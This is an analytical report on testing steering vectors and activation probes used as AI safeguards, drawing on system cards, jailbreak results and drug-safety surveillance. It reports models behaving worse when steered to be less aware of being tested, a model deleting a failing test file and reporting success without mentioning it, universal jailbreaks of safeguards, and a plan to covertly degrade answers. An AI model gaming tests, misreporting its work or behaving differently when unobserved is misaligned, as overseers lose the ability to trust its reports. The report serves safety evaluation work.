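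When comparing steered and unsteered answers, the operator should examine the answers that change as well as the averages. Suppose steering stops 15 successful attacks in a test but causes five new ones among requests that the model used to refuse. The net improvement is ten, but the five new failures may share a topic or language that the operator can exclude. Reviewers should also compare some pairs of answers without knowing which came from the steered copy and without a checklist, since a checklist covers only known behaviours.

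Random vectors are a useful control, but they may be too easy to outperform. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) proposes comparing a vector with one built for a competing target. For the explosives defence, this could be a vector for refusing medical questions. If the medical vector blocks as many requests about explosives as the explosives vector does, the explosives vector is probably a general refusal vector, and the operator should expect it to wrongly refuse requests on many subjects.

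### Correcting for many comparisons

A search across many behaviours turns up some apparent side effects by chance. CC-Delta's search across many features carried the same risk, so Ong and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit the expected share of false positives among the features it selected.

The correction uses p-values, each of which is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if steering had no effect. Suppose an operator tests ten behaviours, and the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.030, with the rest above 0.2. For a 5% limit, the correction compares the smallest with 0.005, the next with 0.010, and so on in steps of 0.005. The first four are below their limits, but 0.030 is above 0.025 and the later values also fail. The operator therefore reports four side effects, instead of the five it would have reported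 without the correction.

This is a sensible way to sort through a long list, but it should not be used to clear a tool for release. A non-significant result can mean that the test was too small, and correcting for many comparisons makes real effects easier to miss. For the few harms that matter most, the operator should set the largest acceptable increase in advance and clear the tool only if the data rule out anything larger.

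Showing that a side effect stays within its limit can take many prompts. Under the invented defence, wrong refusals may rise by at most 0.5 percentage points. Suppose steering changes the verdict on 1% of harmless prompts, half in each direction, so the true increase is zero. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a 0.5-point increase with 95% confidence, the operator would need about 2,500 prompts, each tested with and without steering. If the true increase were 0.4 points, the operator would need about 62,000.

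Average shifts are easier to measure. Ong and colleagues could detect changes of about 0.1 points with 96 prompts. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so detecting a change of 0.05 would take about four times as many, or nearly 400.

### The rule of three

For a rare and serious harm, the ideal test result is no cases at all, but zero cases in a test does not mean zero risk. If each answer independently has a probability p of being harmful, the chance of seeing no harm in n answers is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

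(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. Korznikov and colleagues' unsteered models complied with none of 100 harmful requests, so the upper bound on their compliance rate for similar requests is about 3%.

Suppose the operator worries that steering will make the model say that two medicines are safe together when they are not. The service receives a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 ask about combining medicines. If steering causes a dangerous answer to one in 1,000 of those questions, it causes one a day, or one per million prompts. To rule out a higher rate, the operator would need to find no dangerous answers in three million randomly sampled prompts, or in 3,000 questions about combining medicines.

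Even if none of the 3,000 answers were dangerous, the upper bound would still be one dangerous answer a day. Lowering it to one a month would take about 90,000 questions with no dangerous answers. If one of the 3,000 answers is dangerous, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 0.16%, and the operator has a specific failure to investigate. Since the unsteered model makes mistakes too, the operator should count cases where only the steered copy gives a dangerous answer. A second unsteered run would show how often answers become dangerous by chance.

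The rule assumes independent trials. The 2,500 prompts in Goyal and Daumé's jailbreak test combined 25 jailbreak texts with 100 harmful requests. If success depended entirely on the jailbreak text, the test would contain only 25 independent trials, and finding no successes would give an upper bound of about 12%, not 0.12%. Rewording a few medical questions thousands of times would create the same problem.

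The rule also assumes that the judge catches every harmful answer. If it catches only 80%, the bound for 3,000 questions rises from one in 1,000 to one in 800. Korznikov and colleagues report that 94% of the answers their judge flagged were harmful, but that figure doesn't measure how many harmful answers the judge missed. An operator therefore also needs people to check a sample of the answers the judge passed.

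Testing many harms weakens the guarantee further. Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so with 60 harms, as many as three bounds could be too low on average. To be 95% confident in all 60 at once, the operator should replace 3/n with about 7.1/n, because ln(60/0.05) is about 7.1. Keeping every bound at one in 1,000 would then require about 7,100 clean answers for each harm.

The bound applies only to prompts like those in the test. Three thousand safe answers to short English questions are weak evidence about long conversations in Spanish. Some harms are also too rare to find in any test before release.

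## What laboratories have deployed and what evidence they published

AI developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document that describes its abilities, safety tests and safeguards. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic used these cards to disclose three uses of interpretability tools on their leading models. OpenAI added probes that can interrupt GPT-5.6 while it answers. Anthropic announced safeguards, possibly including steering, that would secretly weaken some of Claude Fable 5's answers. Anthropic also steered Claude Mythos Preview in tests before release, to see how it behaved when it was less aware of being tested. For each use, this section covers what the company claimed, what it tested, how much of the evidence it published, and what outsiders still have to take on trust.

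### OpenAI's activation classifiers

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 as three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. It treated all three as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and gave Sol and Terra a new safeguard based on activation classifiers, its term for probes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how the safeguard works in higher-risk uses. The classifiers read the model's activations as it writes. If they indicate that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the output while a separate check examines the content. The system blocks the answer if the check confirms the harm, and resumes the output if it doesn't. OpenAI trains and tunes the classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

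Pausing a response when a probe flags it is sensible. If the second check works, a false alarm briefly delays the answer instead of blocking it, and a true alarm comes before the user has read the harmful part. Google's probes for Gemini, by contrast, monitor only the user's input, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of recent papers.

OpenAI also uses activation classifiers, alongside older classifiers, to sort all of Sol's and Terra's conversations by topic. If any classifier classifies a message as concerning biology or cybersecurity, a language model called the safety reasoner determines whether the answer is dangerous enough to block. OpenAI tested the whole system on a deliberately difficult set of expert-checked cases, which included borderline or plausibly high-risk conversations from real traffic, cases from the company's own investigators, and synthetic cases.

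| Recall of the whole system | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |
| Prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Generated answers | 89.7% | 79.8% |

The overall figures are higher than the ones below them, presumably because the system can catch a case at either the prompt or the answer. If the two checks failed independently, together they would miss about 1.3% of the biology cases (12.3% × 10.3%) and 5.1% of the cybersecurity cases, but the system missed 5.2% and 19.4%. If the system does work this way, a cybersecurity case that gets past the check on answers almost always gets past the check on prompts too, so adding the prompt check to the answer check raises the share caught by less than 1 percentage point.

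OpenAI doesn't give a false positive rate for this system, so the recall figures are hard to judge. It reports that Sol avoided unnecessary refusals on 98.9% of harmless biology prompts, but that figure is for the model without any monitor.

OpenAI also does not report how well the activation classifiers perform alone, or how well the system would perform without them. It found that the safety reasoner performed about as well as it had for GPT-5.5, the previous model. The new classifiers may have raised the system's recall a lot or hardly at all.

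According to the card, Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much "potentially harmful activity" as those of earlier models. This figure doesn't show how many of the blocks are correct. Suppose the old safeguards blocked 100 conversations a day and the new ones block 1,000. If 2,000 conversations a day are real attacks, all of the extra blocks could be correct, but if only 150 are, at least 850 of the 1,000 blocks are mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can hinder harmless users, and lets people in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

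OpenAI published more about attacks. It used over 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, using the best jailbreak, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack's success rate was 10.0%, and it fell to zero after OpenAI made further changes. Because OpenAI made those changes in response to this attack, the result shows that it fixed one weakness but is little evidence of how well the safeguards would stop the next attack.

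The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them, with no apparent loss of ability. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block these jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

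This result matters more than an ordinary list of jailbreaks would, because it concerns a universal jailbreak, which OpenAI had designed the safeguards to prevent. OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that work on a single task, since a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model and an attacker would need a new jailbreak for each. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker could reuse the same one throughout the attack.

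However, the institute's testers could see the safety reasoner's written reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in. Real attackers see none of this and would probably need longer. They also risk losing their accounts, because OpenAI looks for suspicious patterns across conversations.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI kept the same design for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes an outside test that comes closer to measuring false positives. SecureBio gave the protected models one set of biology requests that they should refuse and another that they should answer.

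| SecureBio's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that should be refused: refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests: allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

Wrong refusals therefore rose from about 1% to 4.7%. If one biology request in 100 should be refused, then out of 10,000 requests Astra would refuse about 17 more harmful ones than Sol and about 366 more harmless ones, or about 22 harmless requests for each additional harmful one. This estimate may be too high, because SecureBio's harmless requests may be closer to the borderline than everyday questions. The test also counts evasive answers as refusals.

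These figures still don't show what the activation classifiers contribute, because OpenAI had also trained Astra itself to refuse more. *Path to Astra* (2026), a post OpenAI published two days before the release, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. It also warns that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including long agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, but doesn't estimate how often.

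Four private testing companies found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them. When OpenAI retried earlier cyber jailbreaks, none produced a working exploit that met its criteria. This result is reassuring about old attacks, but it doesn't address the UK institute's warning, which was about new ones.

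The card's account of jailbreak testing doesn't include a new round by the institute. The institute did test Astra before release, but with the cyber classifiers turned off, to see what the model would attempt on its own (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). The attacks the testers observed are a reason to want good classifiers, but they don't show how well OpenAI's classifiers work.

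### Hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a model reserved for vetted partners, but comes with extra safeguards, most of which are visible to users. For example, when a classifier detects a request about a restricted area of cybersecurity, an older model answers instead and the user is notified.

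The first version of the system card treated requests about developing frontier language models differently, such as requests about building the systems that train them or designing chips for them. Under it, Anthropic would limit Fable's effectiveness on these requests without telling the user, through "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). The last of these methods retrains a small part of a model. The company wanted to avoid speeding up competitors who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards.

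The words "such as" make it unclear which methods Anthropic used. It may have steered answers to real users, or it may have relied on modified prompts and used no steering vectors.

If it did use steering, the case was unusual because the intended effect was a worse answer. A test would have to show that the model became less useful for frontier AI development while remaining just as good at everything else, including other kinds of machine learning. It would also have to establish what "less useful" meant in practice, because leaving out the best idea wastes some of the user's time, while a subtle error in the code could do damage long after the conversation, and the user would have no reason to look for it.

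The quoted passage gives only an estimate of how much traffic the safeguards would affect, which is about 0.03%, or 300 requests in a million, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It doesn't include estimates of how many of those requests would be genuine attempts to develop a frontier model, or how much worse the answers would be.

Weakened answers could also have badly affected a few users, such as a laboratory that relied on Fable for its research, even though the percentage across all traffic was small. If the affected organisations made up 0.1% of customers and sent 0.1% of the traffic, up to 30% of their requests could have received weakened answers. If they were heavy users who sent 1% of the traffic, the share would be up to 3%.

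Objections came within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected several of them:

- Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to losing access to the best tools for his research "in an under the table fashion" and called the policy anti-science.
- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, thought that "secret sabotage" lent weight to the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.
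- Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power.
- Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, feared that the restrictions would hold back AI work on diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's.

Critics made two separate complaints, one about the restriction itself and one about its secrecy. Howard and Neyshabur mainly opposed the restriction, and would have had the same reason to object if Anthropic had announced it to every user. Lambert and Ball objected to both. Willison also objected to the secrecy, disliking a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with its maker's goals.

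Anthropic kept the restriction but said that it would make the safeguards visible. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". The spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers.

On 11 June, two days after the release, Anthropic (2026) revised the system card, according to an unofficial copy. Requests that trigger the safeguard in Anthropic's apps now go to the latest Claude Opus model, and the user learns which model answered. Developers who use the API get a refusal labelled with a reason category by default, but they can choose to send such requests to another model automatically.

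The revised card no longer mentions steering as a way to limit help with AI development. According to its changelog, Anthropic also removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the hidden safeguards because the footnote was no longer relevant. It kept concerns about the model's own welfare that related to those safeguards, but marked them as applying to the earlier version.

The footnote no longer applied to Fable once Anthropic dropped the method, but it would still be useful to anyone else thinking of altering a model this way. Steering towards harmless targets can weaken refusals, so a vector meant to make a model worse at one kind of engineering might also affect its safety. A changelog with the removed text would have kept that evidence available.

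Concealment has one security advantage, because people who see a refusal know they have triggered a classifier and can reword the request until it gets through. But visibility also lets outsiders test the safeguard. A researcher can now send Fable a thousand ordinary machine-learning questions and count how many go to another model. With the hidden version, the researcher would have had to notice that some answers were slightly worse than they should have been, and ordinary users would have had little to report. Under the evidence tiers proposed earlier, an operator that altered answers without telling users would need both a well-tested trigger and a direct comparison of altered and unaltered answers, but Anthropic's announcement included neither.

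### Steering Claude Mythos Preview during tests

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a more detailed version of the earlier experiment in which steering made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware that it was being tested. Anthropic uses the steering only to evaluate the model, and users never receive the steered answers.

Anthropic first estimated how often Mythos Preview was aware of being tested. A language model acting as an auditor had put Mythos Preview through many invented situations, and Anthropic discarded those that openly mentioned an evaluation. For the rest, it used an activation verbaliser, a tool that turns activations into a short plain-language description, such as "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation". The verbaliser or Mythos Preview's own words showed awareness in 7.6% of its turns, and another 9.4% were unclear. In most of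 the 7.6%, Mythos Preview never mentioned its suspicion.

For comparison, Anthropic ran the verbaliser on 465 transcripts of real internal coding work. It found hidden awareness of being tested in only 7 of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%, which suggests that the tool doesn't report such awareness indiscriminately. But ordinary coding is much less dramatic than many of the audits, and Anthropic notes that false readings could be more common in real conversations with higher stakes. A probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the verbaliser, so at least one of the two tools must often have been wrong.

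For the steering, Anthropic built three vectors by subtracting activations on matched pairs of prompts:

- One contrasted agents that recognise a test with agents that don't.
- Another contrasted situations where someone monitors the output with situations where nobody does.
- The last contrasted agents that behave differently when observed with agents that behave the same.

Anthropic then subtracted each vector from the model's activations during the audits. It scaled each vector to 0.1 times the average length of the activations in the model's middle layer, which was roughly the strongest setting that didn't produce noticeable amounts of gibberish.

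The control vectors are the best part of the design. Anthropic built them from pairs of ordinary sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving, rather than drawing random directions. The control vectors were therefore made the same way as the real ones and differed mainly in their subject.

Subtracting the awareness vectors made the model mention tests less often and moderately increased its misaligned behaviour. The increase was largest for cooperation with human misuse, and smaller for following harmful system prompts and deceiving users. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, even with steering. Steering had limited effects on power-seeking and self-preservation. The control vectors had smaller effects or no statistically significant effects. The steered model still misbehaved less often than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude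 Sonnet 4.6.

This is good evidence that the effect wasn't just general disruption, but weaker evidence that awareness of tests had kept the model well behaved. Prompts about recognising a test may also differ from their paired prompts in how suspicious the agent is. If the vectors made the model less suspicious in general, it would comply with more harmful requests even if awareness of tests played no part, and the largest effect was on compliance with such requests. A vector for distrust of strangers would have been a stricter control. Unrelated vectors also damage refusals so unevenly that a few control vectors can't show the full range of steering's accidental effects.

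The small effects on deception and self-preservation are also hard to interpret. The model may behave well in these respects whether or not it suspects a test, or the steering may have left much of its awareness of being tested in place. Anthropic reports that the steered model talked about tests less, but most of the awareness that the verbaliser had detected was unspoken. Running the verbaliser on the steered model would help to distinguish the two explanations.

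Anthropic acknowledges that it ran the experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview, in audit situations slightly different from those in its main results. The experiment therefore did not measure the behaviour of the model that its partners received. This would weaken a claim about the exact rate more than it weakens the general conclusion that awareness of tests can hide some misbehaviour.

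Another case in the card shows the danger of relying on a single tool. Anthropic's engineers told Mythos Preview to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and later reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbaliser produced phrases such as "worry about 'penalized for deleting tests'". A search with an SAE found a feature related to knowingly breaking rules, but none for awareness of being graded. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbaliser and suspected that its SAEs were too small to have learned the feature. If so, using the SAE alone would have missed the model's thoughts about being graded. Anthropic did not test whether such thoughts affected the model's behaviour.

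Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, describes another experiment that tried to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, and concludes that this awareness had only modest effects on behaviour. The June card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 again reported significant rates of test awareness, including awareness the models did not put into words.

An outsider can't tell how much any of these results counted in the decision to release a model. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview mainly because of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and judged the overall risk from misalignment to be very low, though higher than for earlier models. In its account of the steering, Anthropic doesn't specify how large an increase in misbehaviour would have changed that judgement. The result would have been much more informative if Anthropic had set such a limit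 before the experiment, because readers could then see whether the model had passed.

### How much secrecy is justified

OpenAI describes the safeguards section of its GPT-5.6 card as a public summary of an internal report containing details that might help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold thresholds, policy wording and working jailbreaks, but not the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, which would be very useful to customers and of little use to attackers. Researchers at Google and Anthropic did publish figures on harmless or live traffic for their own misuse probes.

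When evidence must stay secret, a company can give outside testers confidential access, as OpenAI did with the UK institute. The institute's findings were less flattering than any of the figures OpenAI calculated itself, and OpenAI deserves credit for including them. But the institute was looking for jailbreaks, so its work doesn't supply the missing evidence on false positives. The institute also didn't decide whether the evidence was good enough. Unlike a drug company, OpenAI made the final decision itself, and it released GPT-5.6 although the institute expected more jailbreaks.

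## Finding unknown side effects after release

Drug trials are too small and too short to reveal every side effect. Most of the trials behind US approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge. Rare or slow harms tend to appear only when many more people take the drug for longer, so regulators keep looking for them after approval.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed the 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. It counted safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a US label) and FDA safety communications. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the medicines (32%) had at least one such event, and the first came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. Medicines with accelerated approval,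 which often rests on a surrogate measure, had more than twice the rate of events.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. That count includes ordinary new warnings, so it isn't directly comparable with the 32%.

Finding a side effect after four years would be too late for a model that stays in service for only one year. But a chat service with a million prompts a day produces evidence about side effects much faster than a drug does, if somebody examines the answers.

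### How medicine collects evidence after approval

The simplest source of evidence is the spontaneous report, in which a doctor, patient or company tells the regulator about a suspected side effect without having to prove that the drug caused it. Analysts then look for drugs that are reported with a particular problem unusually often. This is called disproportionality analysis, and one common measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR).

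| | Reports of heart-valve damage | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | 40 | 960 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 199,500 |

PRR = (40/1,000) / (500/200,000) = 0.04 / 0.0025 = 16

Analysts often consider a PRR worth investigating if it is at least 2, is based on three or more cases, and passes a statistical check against chance. The ratio compares shares of reports, not risks, so a PRR of 16 doesn't mean the drug makes valve damage 16 times as likely. If a newspaper story prompted doctors to report another 40 old cases, the PRR would rise to about 31 with no change in the risk. If the drug also caused a lot of nausea, the nausea reports would lower the PRR for valve damage.

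Spontaneous reports also lack a denominator, the number of people who took the drug. Forty cases would be alarming among 1,000 patients but might be coincidence among four million. And doctors report only some of the cases they see, often because they don't suspect the drug.

Active surveillance lets analysts estimate how common a side effect is among everyone who took a drug. In the FDA's Sentinel system, they search insurance claims and health records, which include people who took the drug and stayed well. These searches can detect only harms that a doctor has diagnosed and recorded. The FDA can also order a company to run further studies after approval, under four legal authorities, as *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* explains. If a drug is dangerous but valuable, the FDA can restrict who may prescribe, dispense and receive it, and if those restrictions aren't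 enough, the drug comes off the market.

### Fenfluramine's withdrawal and return

The FDA approved two appetite suppressants, phentermine in 1959 and fenfluramine in 1973, each for short-term use on its own. In the 1990s doctors began prescribing them together off-label, hoping for a stronger effect with fewer side effects (Samanta, *Fenfluramine*, 2022). The combination, known as fen-phen, became extremely popular, and many patients took it for far longer than a few weeks. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that 1.2 to 4.7 million Americans had taken fenfluramine or its close relative dexfenfluramine (*Cardiac Valvulopathy Associated with Exposure to Fenfluramine or Dexfenfluramine*, 1997).

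Technicians who performed heart scans in Fargo, North Dakota, were the first to suspect a link between the diet drugs fenfluramine and phentermine and heart valve damage, according to NEJM Journal Watch (1997). At the Mayo Clinic, a surgeon asked the hospital pharmacy whether anyone had reported valve problems with the drugs, and the pharmacy said no (*New York Times* report of July 1997, reproduced by Dartmouth). Heidi Connolly, a doctor at the clinic, then saw more patients with valve problems who had taken the drugs, and learned that a colleague in Fargo had seen them too. *Valvular Heart Disease Associated with Fenfluramine–Phentermine* (Connolly, Crary and colleagues, 1997) described 24 women with damaged valves, five of whom had needed surgery.

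The cases became public on 8 July 1997. The FDA issued an advisory the same day and then wrote to 700,000 doctors and institutions asking them to report similar cases. By the end of September it had received 144 reports, of which 113 contained enough information and met its definition of valve disease. Of those 113 patients, 27 had needed valve replacements, and three of the 27 had died after surgery.

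If those 113 had been all the cases, the risk would have been between one in 11,000 and one in 42,000. But doctors at five sites had meanwhile scanned 284 patients with no obvious history of heart disease and found valve disease in about a third, compared with an expected rate of 5% or less. On 15 September, ten weeks after the first public report, the manufacturers withdrew fenfluramine and dexfenfluramine.

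The scan surveys had no untreated comparison group, and most of the patients came from convenience samples, so the estimate of a third may be too high. But even an excess of five percentage points would have meant 60,000 affected people among 1.2 million users, more than 500 times the number of confirmed reports. Doctors using a stethoscope would have missed most of them, since only 17% of the affected patients in the surveys had an audible murmur. The original 24 cases were valuable because doctors learned from them what to look for, but, as *Valve Disease and Diet Pills* points out, they could not show how common the damage was.

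Fenfluramine had also helped some children with epilepsy. With government permission, a Belgian group kept treating a few patients, and the results led to randomised trials in Dravet syndrome, a rare and severe childhood epilepsy. In one trial of 119 patients, the higher dose reduced monthly convulsive seizures by 62% relative to placebo. The FDA approved fenfluramine for Dravet syndrome in 2020 and for Lennox–Gastaut syndrome, another severe epilepsy, in 2022.

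*Drug repurposing for rare* describes the epilepsy doses as two to four times lower than the earlier ones, which is true in milligrams but not always per kilogram of body weight. The maximum is now 26 mg a day, while the women in the 1997 series typically took 40 to 60 mg. Those women weighed 96 kg on average, so they took about 0.4 to 0.6 mg per kilogram, and a small child with epilepsy can receive 0.7. Samanta notes that children also clear the drug faster, so their blood levels may be no higher. Steering strengths should likewise be compared relative to the normal size of each model's activations, because a multiplier of 4 can be mild in one model and extreme in another.

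The new approval came with strict monitoring. According to UCB's *FINTEPLA prescribing information*, patients need a heart scan before treatment, every six months during it, and once more three to six months after it ends. Only certified doctors can prescribe the drug, only certified pharmacies can dispense it, and every patient must enrol in the programme.

No patient developed valve disease or pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the lungs' arteries) in epilepsy trials of fenfluramine lasting up to three years, but doctors have since reported cases of both. *Reversible Pulmonary Arterial Hypertension Due to Fenfluramine in a Young Child* (Ndukwe, Parkey and colleagues, 2026) describes a child under two, younger than the US label allows, who developed pulmonary hypertension after a year on the drug. The child had no symptoms, so only a scan revealed it. The condition resolved after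 doctors stopped the drug, but the seizures got worse.

### Silent running and replay

AI operators have no standard for monitoring a probe or steering vector after release. The methods below are adapted from medicine, and software companies already use several of them for other purposes.

A probe can first score live traffic without acting on it, as Anthropic's misuse cascade did. Steering is harder to test this way, because the operator has to generate a second, steered answer that the user never sees. Each test also covers only one reply, since the user's next message responds to the unsteered answer.

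The operator can also replay past traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al.) describes how OpenAI does this for new models. The team takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and the last answer, and has the new model write a replacement. Automatic graders count how often the replacements show each of 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The team uses these rates as a forecast, which it checks by repeating the count on real traffic after release.

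OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card gives a median error of 1.2-fold for GPT-5.5 replayed on its own traffic, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be estimated at between 8.3 and 12. This error measures how faithfully the replay reproduces known behaviour, not how well it predicts a new model's. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold for forecasts.

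Some forecasts were much further off. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error came from fixable differences between the replay software and the live service. For kinds of disallowed content whose rates changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But its forecasts of the rates themselves were, overall, only about as accurate as assuming no change from the previous model.

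Testing a steering vector should be easier than forecasting a new model's behavior, because the operator can replay the same prompts through the same model with and without the vector. Flaws in the replay affect both sets of answers, so they partly cancel out in the comparison. OpenAI compares one simulation with another for this reason.

Replay has limits that matter for safeguards. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Past conversations can't show how users or attackers will adapt. The ChatGPT study also left out business customers, developers using the API, and conversations with attached files. An operator that mainly serves companies would therefore have to replay its own traffic, with its customers' permission. An operator without suitable logs could use public conversations, but when OpenAI tried this, the average error rose from 1.75-fold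 to 2.44-fold.

Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and websites that have since changed. OpenAI had a second model imitate the tools. When the imitator had only basic information, another model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the imitator had a copy of the code and records of past tool use, the rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

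### How much traffic a rare harm takes

Replay and silent running still leave users' reactions untested, so the next step is to release the tool to a random share of users and compare them with the rest. The comparison can take a surprising amount of traffic. Suppose 10 in 100,000 answers are normally harmful in some way, and the operator wants to know whether steering raises this to 12. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

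n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)² = 7.84 × 0.00022 / 0.00002² ≈ 4.3 million prompts

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.84 comes from the chosen chance of detection and significance level. If the operator leaves only a small share of traffic unsteered, that group fills slowly and the test takes much longer:

| Share left unsteered | Total prompts needed | Days at a million prompts a day |
|---|---|---|
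| 50% | 8.6 million | 9 |
| 10% | 22 million | 22 |
| 1% | 198 million | 198 |

A doubling of the harm, from 10 to 20 in 100,000, would take only about 470,000 prompts with an even split.

These figures assume a perfect grader. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the operator has to distinguish about 110 flags per 100,000 answers from 112, which takes roughly 43 million prompts per group. For rare harms, a better grader can save more time than extra traffic.

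Replay can reduce the number of prompts needed because both versions answer the same ones. If steering causes three new harmful answers per 100,000 prompts and prevents one, about 780,000 prompts are enough to detect the increase. That advantage disappears if the harmful answers are mostly random, with the same prompt producing a harmful answer on one attempt and not on the next.

The operator should assign each account, rather than each prompt, to a group. Otherwise a user could get both versions in one conversation, and an attacker whose request failed could resend it and might get the other version.

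### When nobody can go untreated

An untreated group is reasonable when the worst outcome is a rude reply, but much harder to defend when the tool is meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons. The people at risk are outsiders who never agreed to the experiment, and attackers can search for unprotected accounts. If 1% of accounts are unprotected, someone who opens 100 accounts has a 63% chance of getting at least one without protection.

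Medicine deals with a similar problem by testing a new drug against the best existing treatment instead of a placebo. An operator can likewise keep the old safeguard on for the comparison group. This comparison shows whether the new tool is better than the old one, which is usually what the operator has to decide.

If there is no old safeguard, the operator can generate unprotected answers in a closed system and show them only to graders. Staff can also send planted attacks through ordinary accounts to check that the live defence responds. To find side effects on harmless users, the operator could turn steering off for a random share of the prompts that a separate filter has cleared. This test would provide little evidence about borderline prompts, where wrong refusals are most likely.

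Comparing the weeks before and after launch is the weakest substitute. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of bad behaviour varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, though changes to system prompts may explain part of that. A rise in bad behaviour after launch could therefore be unrelated to the tool.

### User reports and hidden changes

User reports are more informative for an AI service than for a drug, because the operator knows how many people were exposed. Suppose 60 of 100,000 steered users complain about refused medical questions, compared with 180 of 900,000 unsteered users. That is 6 per 10,000 against 2 per 10,000, so steered users complain three times as often. Under-reporting doesn't distort this ratio as long as users in both groups are equally likely to report a refusal when they get one. This is a reason not to tell users which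 group they are in until the comparison ends, though they should still know that the service runs such tests.

Users can report only what they notice. If a service wrongly refuses 5,000 harmless questions a day and offers a button marked "this was a mistake", it would get 100 reports a day even if users clicked the button for only one refusal in 50. If steering instead makes 5,000 answers a day slightly worse, many users may not notice, and most of those who do will blame the model or their own wording. Similarly, most patients couldn't feel fenfluramine's effect on their heart valves.

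Users do sometimes complain about hidden changes. Earlier in 2026, developers complained that quiet changes to Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had made it worse, according to Fortune (2026). But such complaints are vague, and the operator can't tell from them which of many changes is responsible. Fortune also reported that in the Fable 5 episode, outsiders learned of the hidden safeguard from a 319-page safety document, not from its effects.

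A visible intervention also has to be easy to find. After Anthropic made Fable's safeguards visible, Claude Code recorded a switch to the older model in a separate log instead of in the answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that outside evaluators had to search the logs to work out which model did each task. An operator that wants useful reports should put the notice in the reply, with a label that users can quote when they complain.

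### Auditing what the probe let through

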